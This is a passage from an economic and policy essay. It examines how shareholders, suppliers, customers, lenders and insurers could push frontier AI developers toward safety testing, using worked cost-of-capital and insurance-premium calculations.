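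Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) compared 59 companies that it had asked to set net zero targets with similar companies it had not asked. About ten of the 59 (17%) adopted science-based targets, a higher rate than in either of two comparison groups. This is better evidence than a list of successes, but ten companies is a small number, and NBIM both chose the companies and did the analysis. NBIM's *Climate and nature disclosures 2025* also reports that 72% of companies in a survey considered engagement valuable, though they may have been reluctant to tell a large shareholder otherwise.

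### Does owning the whole market make a fund more cautious?

A company's shareholders have little financial reason to care about damage it does to others, unless it has to pay for that damage. According to the universal owner argument, a fund that holds the whole market does have a reason, because it also owns shares in the companies that are harmed. If criminals use an AI model to break into banks, the fund loses money on its bank shares, even if the developer never pays. Such a fund should therefore want the developer to take precautions that the developer's other shareholders would reject.

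NBIM is close to a universal owner, with about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If a safeguard reduced one developer's value by $40 billion but spared other listed companies $60 billion in expected losses, a fund with 1.5% of every company would lose $600 million on the developer and gain $900 million elsewhere. That fund should support the safeguard, whereas an investor who owned only the developer's shares would oppose it.

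But the fund also owns the companies that profit from AI. Suppose the safeguard delays a model, which costs chipmakers and business customers $30 billion. The total cost is now $70 billion against a benefit of $60 billion, and the fund loses $150 million. In this case, owning the whole market makes the fund less cautious. NBIM's largest holdings in mid-2025 were Nvidia and Microsoft, and its Microsoft shares were worth $50 billion. A fund in that position may well lose more from slower AI growth than it gains from fewer cyberattacks.

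The argument is stronger for catastrophes, because no other holding would make up for the loss. A safeguard that cut the chance of losing the entire $2.3 trillion fund by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $2.3 billion, or nearly 5% of the fund's Microsoft stake. Few funds appear to reason this way in public. Railpen (2026) comes close by treating AI as a risk to a whole portfolio. Its examples include dependence on a few technology and cloud providers, but not loss of control.

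A universal owner also has the least influence over the companies that give it the most reason for caution. A fund that holds only listed shares would suffer from an accident at OpenAI, but it has no vote there and shares in OpenAI's profits only indirectly, through owners such as Microsoft. UAO Research (2026) uses the phrase "long the risk, short the votes" for a related problem at founder-controlled companies. A universal owner also has a financial reason to prevent harm to people who own no shares only if that harm eventually lowers the profits of listed companies.

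Regulation would suit a diversified fund better than engagement, because a rule that binds every developer doesn't shift business to the least careful one. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho argue that a diversified investor would benefit from comprehensive AI regulation. NBIM answers public consultations and meets regulators, but it does not lobby foreign governments.

Index managers have a weaker incentive to engage with companies than the savers they serve. Suppose a manager charges 0.03% a year and its engagement raises the value of its clients' shares by $300 million. The manager earns an extra $90,000 a year, which would hardly pay for one specialist in AI safety. Its rivals' clients own the same companies and would also gain, without their managers spending anything or risking a lawsuit from Texas.

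## Withholding investment or business

An investor whose letters, meetings and votes have achieved nothing can still sell its shares. The buyer's money goes to the seller, so selling can harm the company only through the share price. Sellers have to accept a lower price to attract buyers, who then get the same claim on future profits for less money and so expect a higher return. That return is the company's cost of capital, the return investors require before they will fund it. When it rises, the company has to give up more shares for each dollar it raises, and some projects are no longer worth funding.

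Other buyers cancel most of this effect. A small discount is enough to attract investors who don't share the seller's worries and would otherwise have bought something similar. The seller's votes also pass to someone who probably cares less about the company's conduct. Berk and van Binsbergen make both points in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025) and calculate how much of the effect is left.

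### The arithmetic of divestment

Their model divides the stock market into companies that some investors shun and companies that everyone will hold. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in slides also called *The Impact of Impact Investing*, give this approximation for how much the boycott raises the cost of capital of the shunned companies compared with the others:

MRP × V × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

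MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over a safe asset, historically about 6% a year. V is the shunned companies' share of the market's total value. γ is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who join the boycott, so γ / (1 − γ) measures how much more of the shunned shares everyone else must hold. ρ is the correlation between returns on the two groups of companies. If their returns move almost together, ρ is close to 1 and the last term is close to zero, because investors hardly mind holding more of one group and less of the other.

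Berk and van Binsbergen took their figures from a US share index that screens companies on social criteria. Companies outside the index made up 27% of the market, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with the returns of companies in it. About 2% of mutual fund money was in socially responsible funds. The formula gives an increase of 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points) in a shunned company's annual cost of capital. A company that raised $10 billion would pay an extra $440,000 a year.

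"The Impact of Impact Investing" estimates that divestment changes a company's cost of capital by 10.6 basis points if socially responsible investors hold 33% of the market, the highest industry estimate. It estimates that they would need over 80% to make a significant difference. When companies joined a socially responsible stock index, their share prices rose by 0.24%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

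A single AI company is much smaller than a quarter of the market, which reduces the effect of shunning it. But its shares are more volatile and follow the market less closely, so other investors want more compensation for holding extra shares. The short formula assumes that the shunned shares are as volatile as the market, so for one company the result has to be multiplied by the square of the ratio of the company's volatility to the market's.

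Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. Assume that the whole US market is worth $80 trillion, so that V is 2%. Assume also that Anthropic's shares have a correlation of 0.5 with the rest of the market and are three times as volatile. (They have traded for too short a time to measure either.) If 2% of investors' wealth joins the boycott, the cost of capital rises by

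6% × 2% × (0.02 / 0.98) × 0.75 × 9 ≈ 0.017%

or 1.7 basis points. The next table shows larger boycotts.

| Share of investors' wealth in the boycott | Rise in cost of capital | Extra cost of raising $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 basis points | $17 million a year |
| 20% | 20 basis points | $200 million a year |
| 33% | 40 basis points | $400 million a year |
| 50% | 81 basis points | $810 million a year |

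At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $5 billion every four weeks. If holding back a model for four weeks cost it a tenth of those sales, one such delay a year would cost $500 million. On these assumptions, the extra cost of raising $100 billion would exceed the cost of the delay only if investors with nearly 40% of all the wealth in the market refused to invest in Anthropic.

Founders and employees also own shares, so they lose money when the price falls. If a lasting rise of one basis point in the cost of capital lowers the share price by 0.3%, which is plausible for a company whose profits lie mostly in the future, a 2% boycott would lower it by about 0.5%. Nobody would notice a fall that small, given that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on 20 November alone. The founders would certainly notice a 20% boycott, which would reduce the company's value by about 6%, or nearly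 $100 billion.

The campaign against apartheid offers little encouragement to investors who hope to influence companies by selling their shares. Many investors sold shares in companies linked to South Africa, but *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) reports that a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found no effect on the share prices of South African companies. Share prices can't show whether the campaign helped to turn governments and voters against apartheid.

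### Automatic buyers

Index funds can't join a boycott, and some may soon have to buy Anthropic's shares. Under a rule in force since May 2026, Nasdaq considers a newly listed company for early admission to its index of 100 large companies if it would rank among the top 40 members by market value on its seventh trading day. SpaceX listed on 12 June and joined on 7 July, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic is large enough to qualify, and on the same timetable it would join in mid-December. Funds that track the index would have to buy its shares whatever their managers or savers thought of its safety record. The S&P 500 still requires twelve months of trading and a record of profit, so funds that track it can't buy Anthropic before late 2027.

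Index funds do not have to buy the shares that a protester sells. They buy when a company enters the index and when savers put in more money. If the price falls, the company's weight in the index falls with it, so the funds need not trade. Active investors have to absorb the protester's shares, so the growth of index funds could give a large boycott a greater effect than the formula implies.

### Why voting should beat selling, and where it doesn't

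Broccardo and colleagues compared selling shares with voting in a model where each company can pay a fixed cost to avoid harming others. Paying benefits society if the harm is larger than the cost. Each investor gives some weight, between zero and one, to other people's welfare.

If a safeguard costs a developer $500 million and spares other people $600 million in losses, society gains $100 million overall. An investor who owns a millionth of the developer loses $500 if it adopts the safeguard. If that investor values other people's welfare at only a thousandth of their own, they count society's gain as $100,000 and vote for the safeguard. A binding vote therefore gives the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about other people.

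Selling requires much more of the same people, because each seller gives up a profitable investment while selfish buyers undo part of the effect on the price. Only people who care a great deal will sell, and nobody will if even they wouldn't pay most of the cost of the safeguard themselves. Selling can also push a company to adopt a safeguard that costs more than the harm it prevents, because an investor's willingness to sell isn't simply related to what society gains.

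The advantage of voting over selling shares depends on assumptions that don't hold at most frontier developers. Votes there are usually advisory, and at several the founders alone can decide the outcome. Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who expect such pressure may choose a dual-class structure to resist it. They also find that selling works better than voting when most investors are purely selfish, though it generally falls short of the best result.

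A campaign to sell can also draw more press coverage than a shareholder vote, an advantage the model leaves out. Newspapers cover a vote once or twice, but they can write a new story each time a famous university or pension fund joins a boycott. The campaign then relies on moral leverage, and its effect on the cost of capital hardly matters.

A threat to sell works only if the developer also expects the investor to reinvest once its demands are met. Norway's sovereign wealth fund publishes its holdings, so outsiders can check whether it has kept a promise to reinvest, but they can't easily do this for a private investor.

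### Refusing new money

Refusing to buy new shares keeps money from a company, at least until someone else buys them. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that this achieves much when the company is profitable, because plenty of others will invest. They see more promise in funding something worthwhile that would lose money, since nobody else would.

Frontier developers could be an exception if they need more money than the other investors can supply. The sums they raise are unusually large. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, $65 billion in May, and about $117 billion after fees from its November share sales, according to Zinner. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June offering, or $86 billion with the extra shares its bankers could buy, though it needs money for rockets as well as AI. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March.

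Investors have shown some limits on what they will pay. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Investors got a lower price in both cases but gained no say in how the developer tests its models.

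Anthropic named more than two dozen financial firms that took part in its May round, so the others could probably have replaced any one that dropped out. In November the bankers exercised their full option to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12 billion.

Anthropic will not need to raise more money from investors soon. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, and the money it raised in November covers that and leaves $46 billion, before counting any sales. Payments then rise. If half of the roughly $900 billion total falls due by the end of 2030, payments after the first year will average about $117 billion a year, as much as Anthropic kept from its record listing. If sales grow too slowly to cover these payments, investors will get another chance to set terms.

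An investor who wants to use that chance could follow Berk and van Binsbergen's advice and pay for the safeguard. For example, a fund could give Anthropic $10 billion for shares worth $9.5 billion, on condition that Anthropic holds back each model for four weeks of outside testing. The extra $500 million would cover the cost of one delay in the earlier example. But few pension funds could justify to their members paying that much above the market price.

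Investors can also make it more expensive for a cautious developer to raise capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to value its shares less. If they do, Anthropic's commitment to weigh the public interest against profit will raise its cost of capital.

### Suppliers who became owners and lenders

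The case for an exception is stronger for suppliers, because only a few companies can provide chips and data centres at the scale frontier developers need. Developers want this capacity before their sales can pay for it. Suppliers therefore invest in them, and the developers promise to spend much more with those suppliers. Amazon had invested $18 billion in cash in Anthropic by mid-2026. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

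The table combines details from Zinner, AllMind and Rijo.

| Supplier | What else it is to Anthropic | Power under its contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Owns 14.6% | Up to $15 billion more becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity |
| Google | Owns 13.4%, and competes with it | $10 billion more, on conditions; can tie funding to revenue targets |
| AMD | Bought $2.5 billion of shares | Up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic receives and installs its chips |
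| Broadcom | Bought about $1 billion of shares | Lends up to $42 billion towards rent for its chips, at 9% interest |
| SpaceX | Competes with it through xAI | Can end a contract worth $1.25 billion a month on 90 days' notice |

These conditions concern deliveries, revenue and rent. A revenue target gives Anthropic a reason to release models sooner, so Google's terms probably discourage long testing periods, even if Google never intended that. The November share sale weakened some of the conditions because Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion in cash that had been due later, and only if Anthropic or the supplier met certain targets.

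Anthropic adds the interest on Broadcom's loan to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so the interest compounds. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the arrangement creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

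SpaceX has the simplest threat, which is to withdraw the roughly 325,000 Nvidia chips it rents to Anthropic. Anthropic could hardly replace them in 90 days, so L in the test p × L > C would be very large. But the contract brings SpaceX $15 billion a year, about 80% of its 2025 revenue, so p is low unless SpaceX has another customer for the chips or wants them for xAI. Amazon has a similar problem. Its stake in Anthropic is worth about $230 billion, so any threat that cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would cost Amazon $23 billion.

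No supplier appears to have used such rights to make a developer more careful, but outsiders see only part of these relationships. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 supply, investment and hosting ties. Both parties named each other in only four of them. The prospectus doesn't mention the data company Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

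Lenders to data-centre builders usually take a claim on the building, the equipment and the tenant's rent, which they can enforce if payments stop. In principle, they could require the builder to put a safety clause in the lease. But to enforce it, the builder would have to evict a tenant who was paying on time, and the lenders rely on that rent for repayment.

### How easily customers can leave

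Customers can leave more easily than anyone who finances a data centre. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. About $13.1 billion of it, or 80%, came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to come, less than a sixth of the commitments that fall due in the year after September.

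OpenAI has not published its accounts, so outsiders can't divide its revenue in the same way. It has a large consumer business in ChatGPT, whose subscribers can cancel individually but seldom act together.

Some businesses switch AI suppliers. Anthropic's share of what US companies spend on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in late 2025, according to a survey that AllMind cites, though some of the rise came from new buyers rather than from companies that switched. The survey came from Menlo Ventures, which owns about $25 billion of Anthropic's shares. A business that buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud can switch especially easily because the same cloud also offers rival models.

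Getting enough customers to move together is difficult. At the third-quarter rate, 6,800 customers each spending $100,000 a year would make up 1% of Anthropic's revenue. A cloud company could remove far more revenue at once if it stopped offering Claude, but the companies that would have to do this, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all own shares in Anthropic.

So far, business customers seem to look elsewhere because of price. In June, Axios reported that some were considering cheaper models. Anthropic later cancelled a price rise planned for September on its Sonnet 5 model. Competition for those customers is a likely reason, though the company may have had others.

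### Why fixed bills make caution expensive

Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts its computing and infrastructure costs at about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. Most of the drop came from sales growing faster than costs Anthropic had already agreed to. If sales fell, those costs would take up a larger share of revenue.

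Suppose a hypothetical developer takes in $100 million a month and spends $55 million of it on computing. Delaying a model costs it a tenth of its sales, or $10 million. If it paid only for the computing it used, it would save $5.5 million, for a net loss of $4.5 million. If its computing bills are fixed, it loses the full $10 million unless it can use the idle chips for research or rent them out. Without those uses, fixed bills more than double C, the cost of complying with a demand for delay.

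They have also doubled L if a customer leaves, because the developer still pays for the computing that the customer no longer uses. A customer's threat is therefore as likely to succeed as before, as long as lost sales are the main cost on both sides. Investors and lenders gain more leverage, because a developer that can't cover its bills from sales has to ask them for the difference, and a refusal then could threaten its survival.

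Investors are likely to want growth, however. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, about five to seven times its third-quarter rate, to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. The company is now worth far more than $965 billion. If it slowed down, investors might conclude that it would miss such targets, and the next shares it issued would sell for less.

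An episode in June 2026 suggests that a short delay may cost a developer less than this implies. US export controls forced Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all customers for 18 days, which is not much shorter than the four weeks of testing in the earlier examples. In the following quarter it still took in nearly $17 billion, more than in the first half of the year. However, customers could still use its older models and knew that the government had caused the interruption, and revenue might have grown even faster without it.

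### Boycotts and buyers' demands

Consumer boycotts have a better record than selling shares. In a 1985 study of 90 boycotts, Friedman found that 24 at least partly achieved what the organisers wanted, according to Broccardo and colleagues. He didn't establish whether lower sales or bad publicity made the difference, but later research points mostly to publicity. The campaigns concerned very different products and demands, so 24 in 90 is only a rough guide to how a boycott of an AI developer would do.

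A large business can make its boycott easier to verify. In June 2020, the consumer goods company Unilever said it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter in the US for the rest of the year because of hate speech and divisive content. Anyone could check whether it did. But the announcement doesn't show that Facebook, which now belongs to Meta, changed its policies in response. Advertisers who dislike the content around their ads also want something different from a bank that wants safer AI models.

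Employees may have more leverage than customers. Broccardo and colleagues argue that a boycott by highly qualified workers is more likely to succeed, because a company finds it harder to replace such workers than to find other buyers. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive in 2023 by threatening to quit, but they weren't asking for a safeguard.

Business buyers can negotiate terms in a way that consumers can't. According to Kahn, Anthropic offers them lower prices if they agree to spend a minimum amount over several years and give up the right to cancel. A bank could accept a smaller discount in exchange for a testing clause, with a right to leave if Anthropic breaks it. It would have to negotiate this before signing, because afterwards it could complain about a rushed release but couldn't take its money elsewhere.

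## How insurance pricing could change a developer's conduct

An insurer has a stronger reason than a bank to check whether a developer ran the tests it agreed to, because the insurer may have to pay if an untested model causes harm. It also sees claims from many companies, so it can learn which precautions prevent losses. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" think insurers could therefore make developers more careful, even where no law specifies how to test a model.

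### From a lawsuit to a lower premium

Suppose a court can order a developer to pay for the harm its models cause, and the developer buys liability insurance to avoid a bill it can't afford. Before agreeing to cover the developer, the insurer assesses the risk (underwriting), which includes examining how the developer tests its models and who has access to them. If the developer is careless, the insurer charges it a higher premium than it would charge a careful one, makes it bear a larger part of each loss or refuses to cover it.

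Insurance pricing can change a developer's conduct only if the developer could lose in court. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. Software makers usually disclaim all liability in their customer contracts, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*. Bystanders who signed no contract can still sue, but they generally have to show that the developer was careless or the product defective. Lawmakers have done little to make this easier. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes that the European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability.

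Nobody requires a developer to insure against catastrophes before it releases a model, though business customers often ask AI suppliers for proof of ordinary cover. In oil shipping, by contrast, insurance is hard to avoid. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that nearly all major oil ports require liability insurance before a ship can dock. When the US and its allies cut off most tankers carrying Iranian oil from this insurance in 2012, Iran's exports plummeted.

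### What makes up the premium

An insurer has to charge enough to pay for three things:

premium = expected claims + expenses + (cost of capital × capital held)

Expected claims are the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Expenses include inspections and staff. The insurer also holds capital to pay claims in a bad year, and the investors who supply it want a return.

If a policy covers a developer for $1 billion and there is a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, expected claims are $20 million a year. Outside testing that halves the chance would reduce expected claims by $10 million, and the insurer could pass that saving on through a lower premium. The developer would then have a financial reason to pay for the tests if they cost less than $10 million a year.

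Holding back a model for four weeks costs far more. One such delay a year would cost Anthropic about $500 million on the earlier assumptions. OpenAI's cover is reportedly capped at roughly $300 million, according to CSIS, so even a free policy couldn't save a developer with similar cover $500 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that commercial insurers would cover one company for at most $20 billion. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the article.) With a policy that large, four weeks of testing would have to lower the annual chance of a loss of the full $20 billion by 2.5 percentage points to pay for itself. A discount is therefore much more likely to pay for cheap precautions, such as tighter control over who can copy a model, than for a slower release.

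### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make a developer less careful because the insurer pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a $100 million loss, and a precaution costing $800,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. An uninsured developer would save $1 million a year in expected losses, more than the precaution costs. With full cover at a fixed premium, the developer would spend $800,000 and save nothing.

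A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, restores some of the incentive. But the precaution lowers the chance of a loss by only one percentage point, so it saves the developer 1% of the deductible. The deductible would have to exceed $80 million to justify the spending, which leaves the developer with less than $20 million of cover. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who doubt that insurers make good regulators, argue that a deductible is just the absence of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour.

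If an audit shows the insurer that the developer has taken the precaution, the insurer can cut the premium by $1 million, leaving the developer $200,000 ahead after paying for the precaution. The audit must cost less than that $200,000 to be worthwhile. Audits are easier to justify for large policies because their cost doesn't usually rise in proportion to the amount of cover. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

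An auditor also has to be able to see the precaution. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a nuclear plant whose insurer can't tell how well the plant trains its operators. The insurer could confirm much more easily that the plant had installed a safety device. Similarly, an AI insurer could confirm that an outside laboratory had tested a model, but would find it harder to judge whether managers took the results seriously.

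### One fault, a thousand claims

Insurers rely on losses not all happening at once. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms that use AI, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, about ten firms will claim in a typical year and about 19 in a year so bad that it happens once in 200 years. If the firms all use the same model and one fault in it would hit them all, the insurer will face no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

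The table assumes that the insurer holds enough capital to survive a year of losses so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years, and that its investors require an 8% annual return on that capital.

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | About $190 million | $10 billion |
| Capital held above expected claims | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
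| Annual charge for capital | $7.2 million | $792 million |
| Premium per firm, before expenses | $107,200 | $892,000 |

The shared fault raises the charge for capital 110-fold, although average losses are the same. It also reduces the discount for precautions, so the premium falls least for precautions against the kind of accident that hurts the most people. If better testing cuts the annual chance of a loss from 1% to 0.6%, the premium falls by 39% when losses are independent but by only 4% when they share one cause, because the insurer still has to be ready to pay $10 billion.

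If the chance of the shared fault were 0.4% a year, it would fall below the 1-in-200 (0.5%) threshold. An insurer that followed the rule strictly would hold no capital against the fault, and would collect about $40 million a year for a promise to pay $10 billion.

The $792 million is probably too high for an insurer with other business, because the same capital can back hurricane policies, and a hurricane and a model fault are unlikely to happen in the same year. According to Trout, the US property and casualty industry has a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so it could supply $9.9 billion if enough insurers shared the risk.

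Only the developer can repair a model that other firms rent, and those firms' insurer has no contract with the developer. The insurer could offer a discount to firms that choose a well-tested model, which would give developers a reason to compete on testing. It could also try to recover what it paid in claims by suing the developer, unless the firms had signed away the right to sue.

### Losses larger than the developer's assets

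A company that can't pay its full liability, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has less reason to buy full insurance. The economist Steven Shavell gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. A court could collect only $30,000, so this person treats the accident as a $30,000 loss. Seven tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell showed that someone in this position who doesn't mind risk will buy no insurance, and that someone who dislikes risk will buy it only if their assets are large enough compared with the harm.

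Suppose an AI start-up with $5 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. Full insurance would cost at least $50 million a year. Without insurance, the start-up's own expected loss is only $5 million a year, because it can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year but save the start-up only $2.5 million, so the start-up would reject the precaution if it cost $3 million a year.

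The largest developers can pay more than this example suggests. Trout concluded in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion judgment, but that Anthropic and OpenAI might not. Anthropic could probably pay such a judgment now, because it had about $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after its listing, though it needs the money for computing. A judgment of several hundred billion dollars could still bankrupt it, and no insurer would cover that much.

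Trout earlier treated judgment-proofness (developers' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause) as the industry's main problem, but now puts more weight on three others. Developers are racing for market share, the benefits of one company's safety research go partly to its rivals, and the company that releases the most powerful system first is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer's quote would at least give that company's managers someone else's estimate of the danger and a bill to pay now.

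### Whether insurers reduce risk

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for insurers as private regulators. They argue that insurers are better than governments at collecting some of the information that safety rules need. In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they add that insurers lose money when they get the rules wrong, whereas governments don't pay regulators for performance. Fire insurers founded the body that writes much of the US fire code, and car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

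Abraham and Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers mostly just undo some of the carelessness that insurance causes, and seldom make policyholders safer than they would be without it. Competition is part of the reason, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less now that the risk has fallen.

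The evidence on how insurance affects firms' conduct varies with the kind of risk. In the studies Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective, and so can mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders.

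Cyber insurance is the closest recent comparison for AI insurance, and Schwarcz thinks it went badly. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says insurers had little data because companies kept most attacks secret. Insurers judged customers' security by long questionnaires that missed technical details, and customers resisted more intrusive checks. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also supplied lawyers to oversee investigations, and the lawyers sometimes discouraged anyone from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the record came up in court. This reduced the policyholder's liability without making an attack less likely, and it deprived insurers of evidence they needed.

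Others give cyber insurers more credit. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says insurers' requirements improved security across whole industries, but the article doesn't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones. Tech Policy Press attributes the spread of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, to insurers' worries, though companies under constant attack might have adopted it anyway.

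Cyber insurers have at least priced the risk well on average. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet Trout reports that claims on US cyber policies came to 32% of premiums that year. Ransomware claims later rose sharply, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout attributes the surge to the pandemic, while Schwarcz and Wolff see it as a sign that past claims are a poor guide when attackers change tactics. Either way, an insurer can make money if the premiums it collects from all its customers together are roughly right, even if it doesn't know which customers are careful.

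Trout argues that even a crude premium would help, because a charge that rises with sales discourages developers from deploying models too fast. But such a charge works like a tax, falling equally on a developer that tests for four weeks and one that doesn't test at all.

### Boilers and reactors

Insurers have done better with machines they could inspect. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold factory owners insurance that included regular inspections by its own engineers. Boilers suited this arrangement because engineers could look for corrosion and test the pressure, explosions were common enough to learn from, and one factory's explosion did not set off another's. A frontier developer replaces its models every few months, and there has been no catastrophic AI accident from which inspectors could learn what to look for.

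Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely because its worst accidents are rare and enormous. Private insurers at first refused to cover it, but the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made cover possible by limiting what the industry could owe. The limit is the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), and the federal government backs the private cover. European countries also combine private and public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a treaty that requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state where the plant is and €300 million from the member states together.

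American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. A separate mutual insurer covers the plants' owners and requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to police itself. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recounts that when a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives.

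AI safety campaigners would like someone to have that kind of influence over AI developers. But the institute got its way because it could go to a regulator with the power to close the plant, not through an insurance premium, and AI developers in the US have no equivalent regulator. Government inspectors also visit nuclear plants, so it's hard to say how much insurers have contributed to the industry's safety record. Nuclear accidents are also easy to recognise, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

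### Making cover compulsory

Trout's 2024 proposal would apply the nuclear model to AI. Developers would have to insure themselves against "critical AI occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. They alone would be liable, even without proof of carelessness, up to a cap set by law. In a later article, Trout specifies that the requirement would cover only a few frontier developers and only catastrophic risks, with policies of at least $2 billion and no exclusions for harms such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure.

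Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and Trout doubts that anyone would willingly sell much more than $500 million of coverage. The government would therefore press developers to form a mutual insurer, or force insurers to share the risk. At the 10% rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Even if four weeks of testing eliminated the whole premium, the saving wouldn't cover a delay that cost $500 million.

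The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover. A developer required to have insurance couldn't operate without it, so L, the loss in the test p × L > C, would be the whole business. The insurer could make four weeks of testing a condition of cover, and the developer would comply if it believed the threat. The threat's credibility would depend on who owned the insurer. Alphabet and Microsoft have their own insurance subsidiaries, known as captives, which would be unlikely to shut down their parents, so Trout would not let them provide the cover. A mutual might be more willing to refuse cover, but its members would be voting on their rivals and sometimes on companies they had invested in, as Google would be with Anthropic.

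Liability without proof of carelessness matters to this plan because, under the usual negligence rule, a developer can defend itself by showing that it did what others in the industry do. A single insurer that covered every developer would therefore have a reason to keep the industry's standards low, since higher standards would make more of its customers liable.

Compulsory insurance can also make people less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Uninsured, this person gains $100 by lowering the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of compulsory insurance, the gain is $500 if the insurer can see the precaution and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't see it, the insurance makes the person less careful than before, and the state might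 do better to require a minimum level of assets instead.

Trout doubts that an asset requirement would change much at a frontier developer, and suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave no differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. If that is right, the same managers are unlikely to care about a $200 million premium, so Trout's case depends on the insurer imposing conditions. Schwarcz and Wolff object that nobody yet knows which safeguards to require. They would start with compulsory incident reporting, as in California's 2025 law, so that insurers and regulators could find out. Trout accepts that the problem is serious but points out that a government agency would face it too.

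Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also favours compulsory insurance, would have it pay only after a developer had used up its own assets, so that the developer had more to lose. Some harms would exceed both the assets and the insurance. For these, Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation. Weil has proposed awarding them in smaller cases that could have turned out far worse. Suppose one in a thousand failures of a certain kind would cause $1 trillion of harm. A court could add $1 billion to the damages for each lesser failure of that kind, so the developer would pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened.

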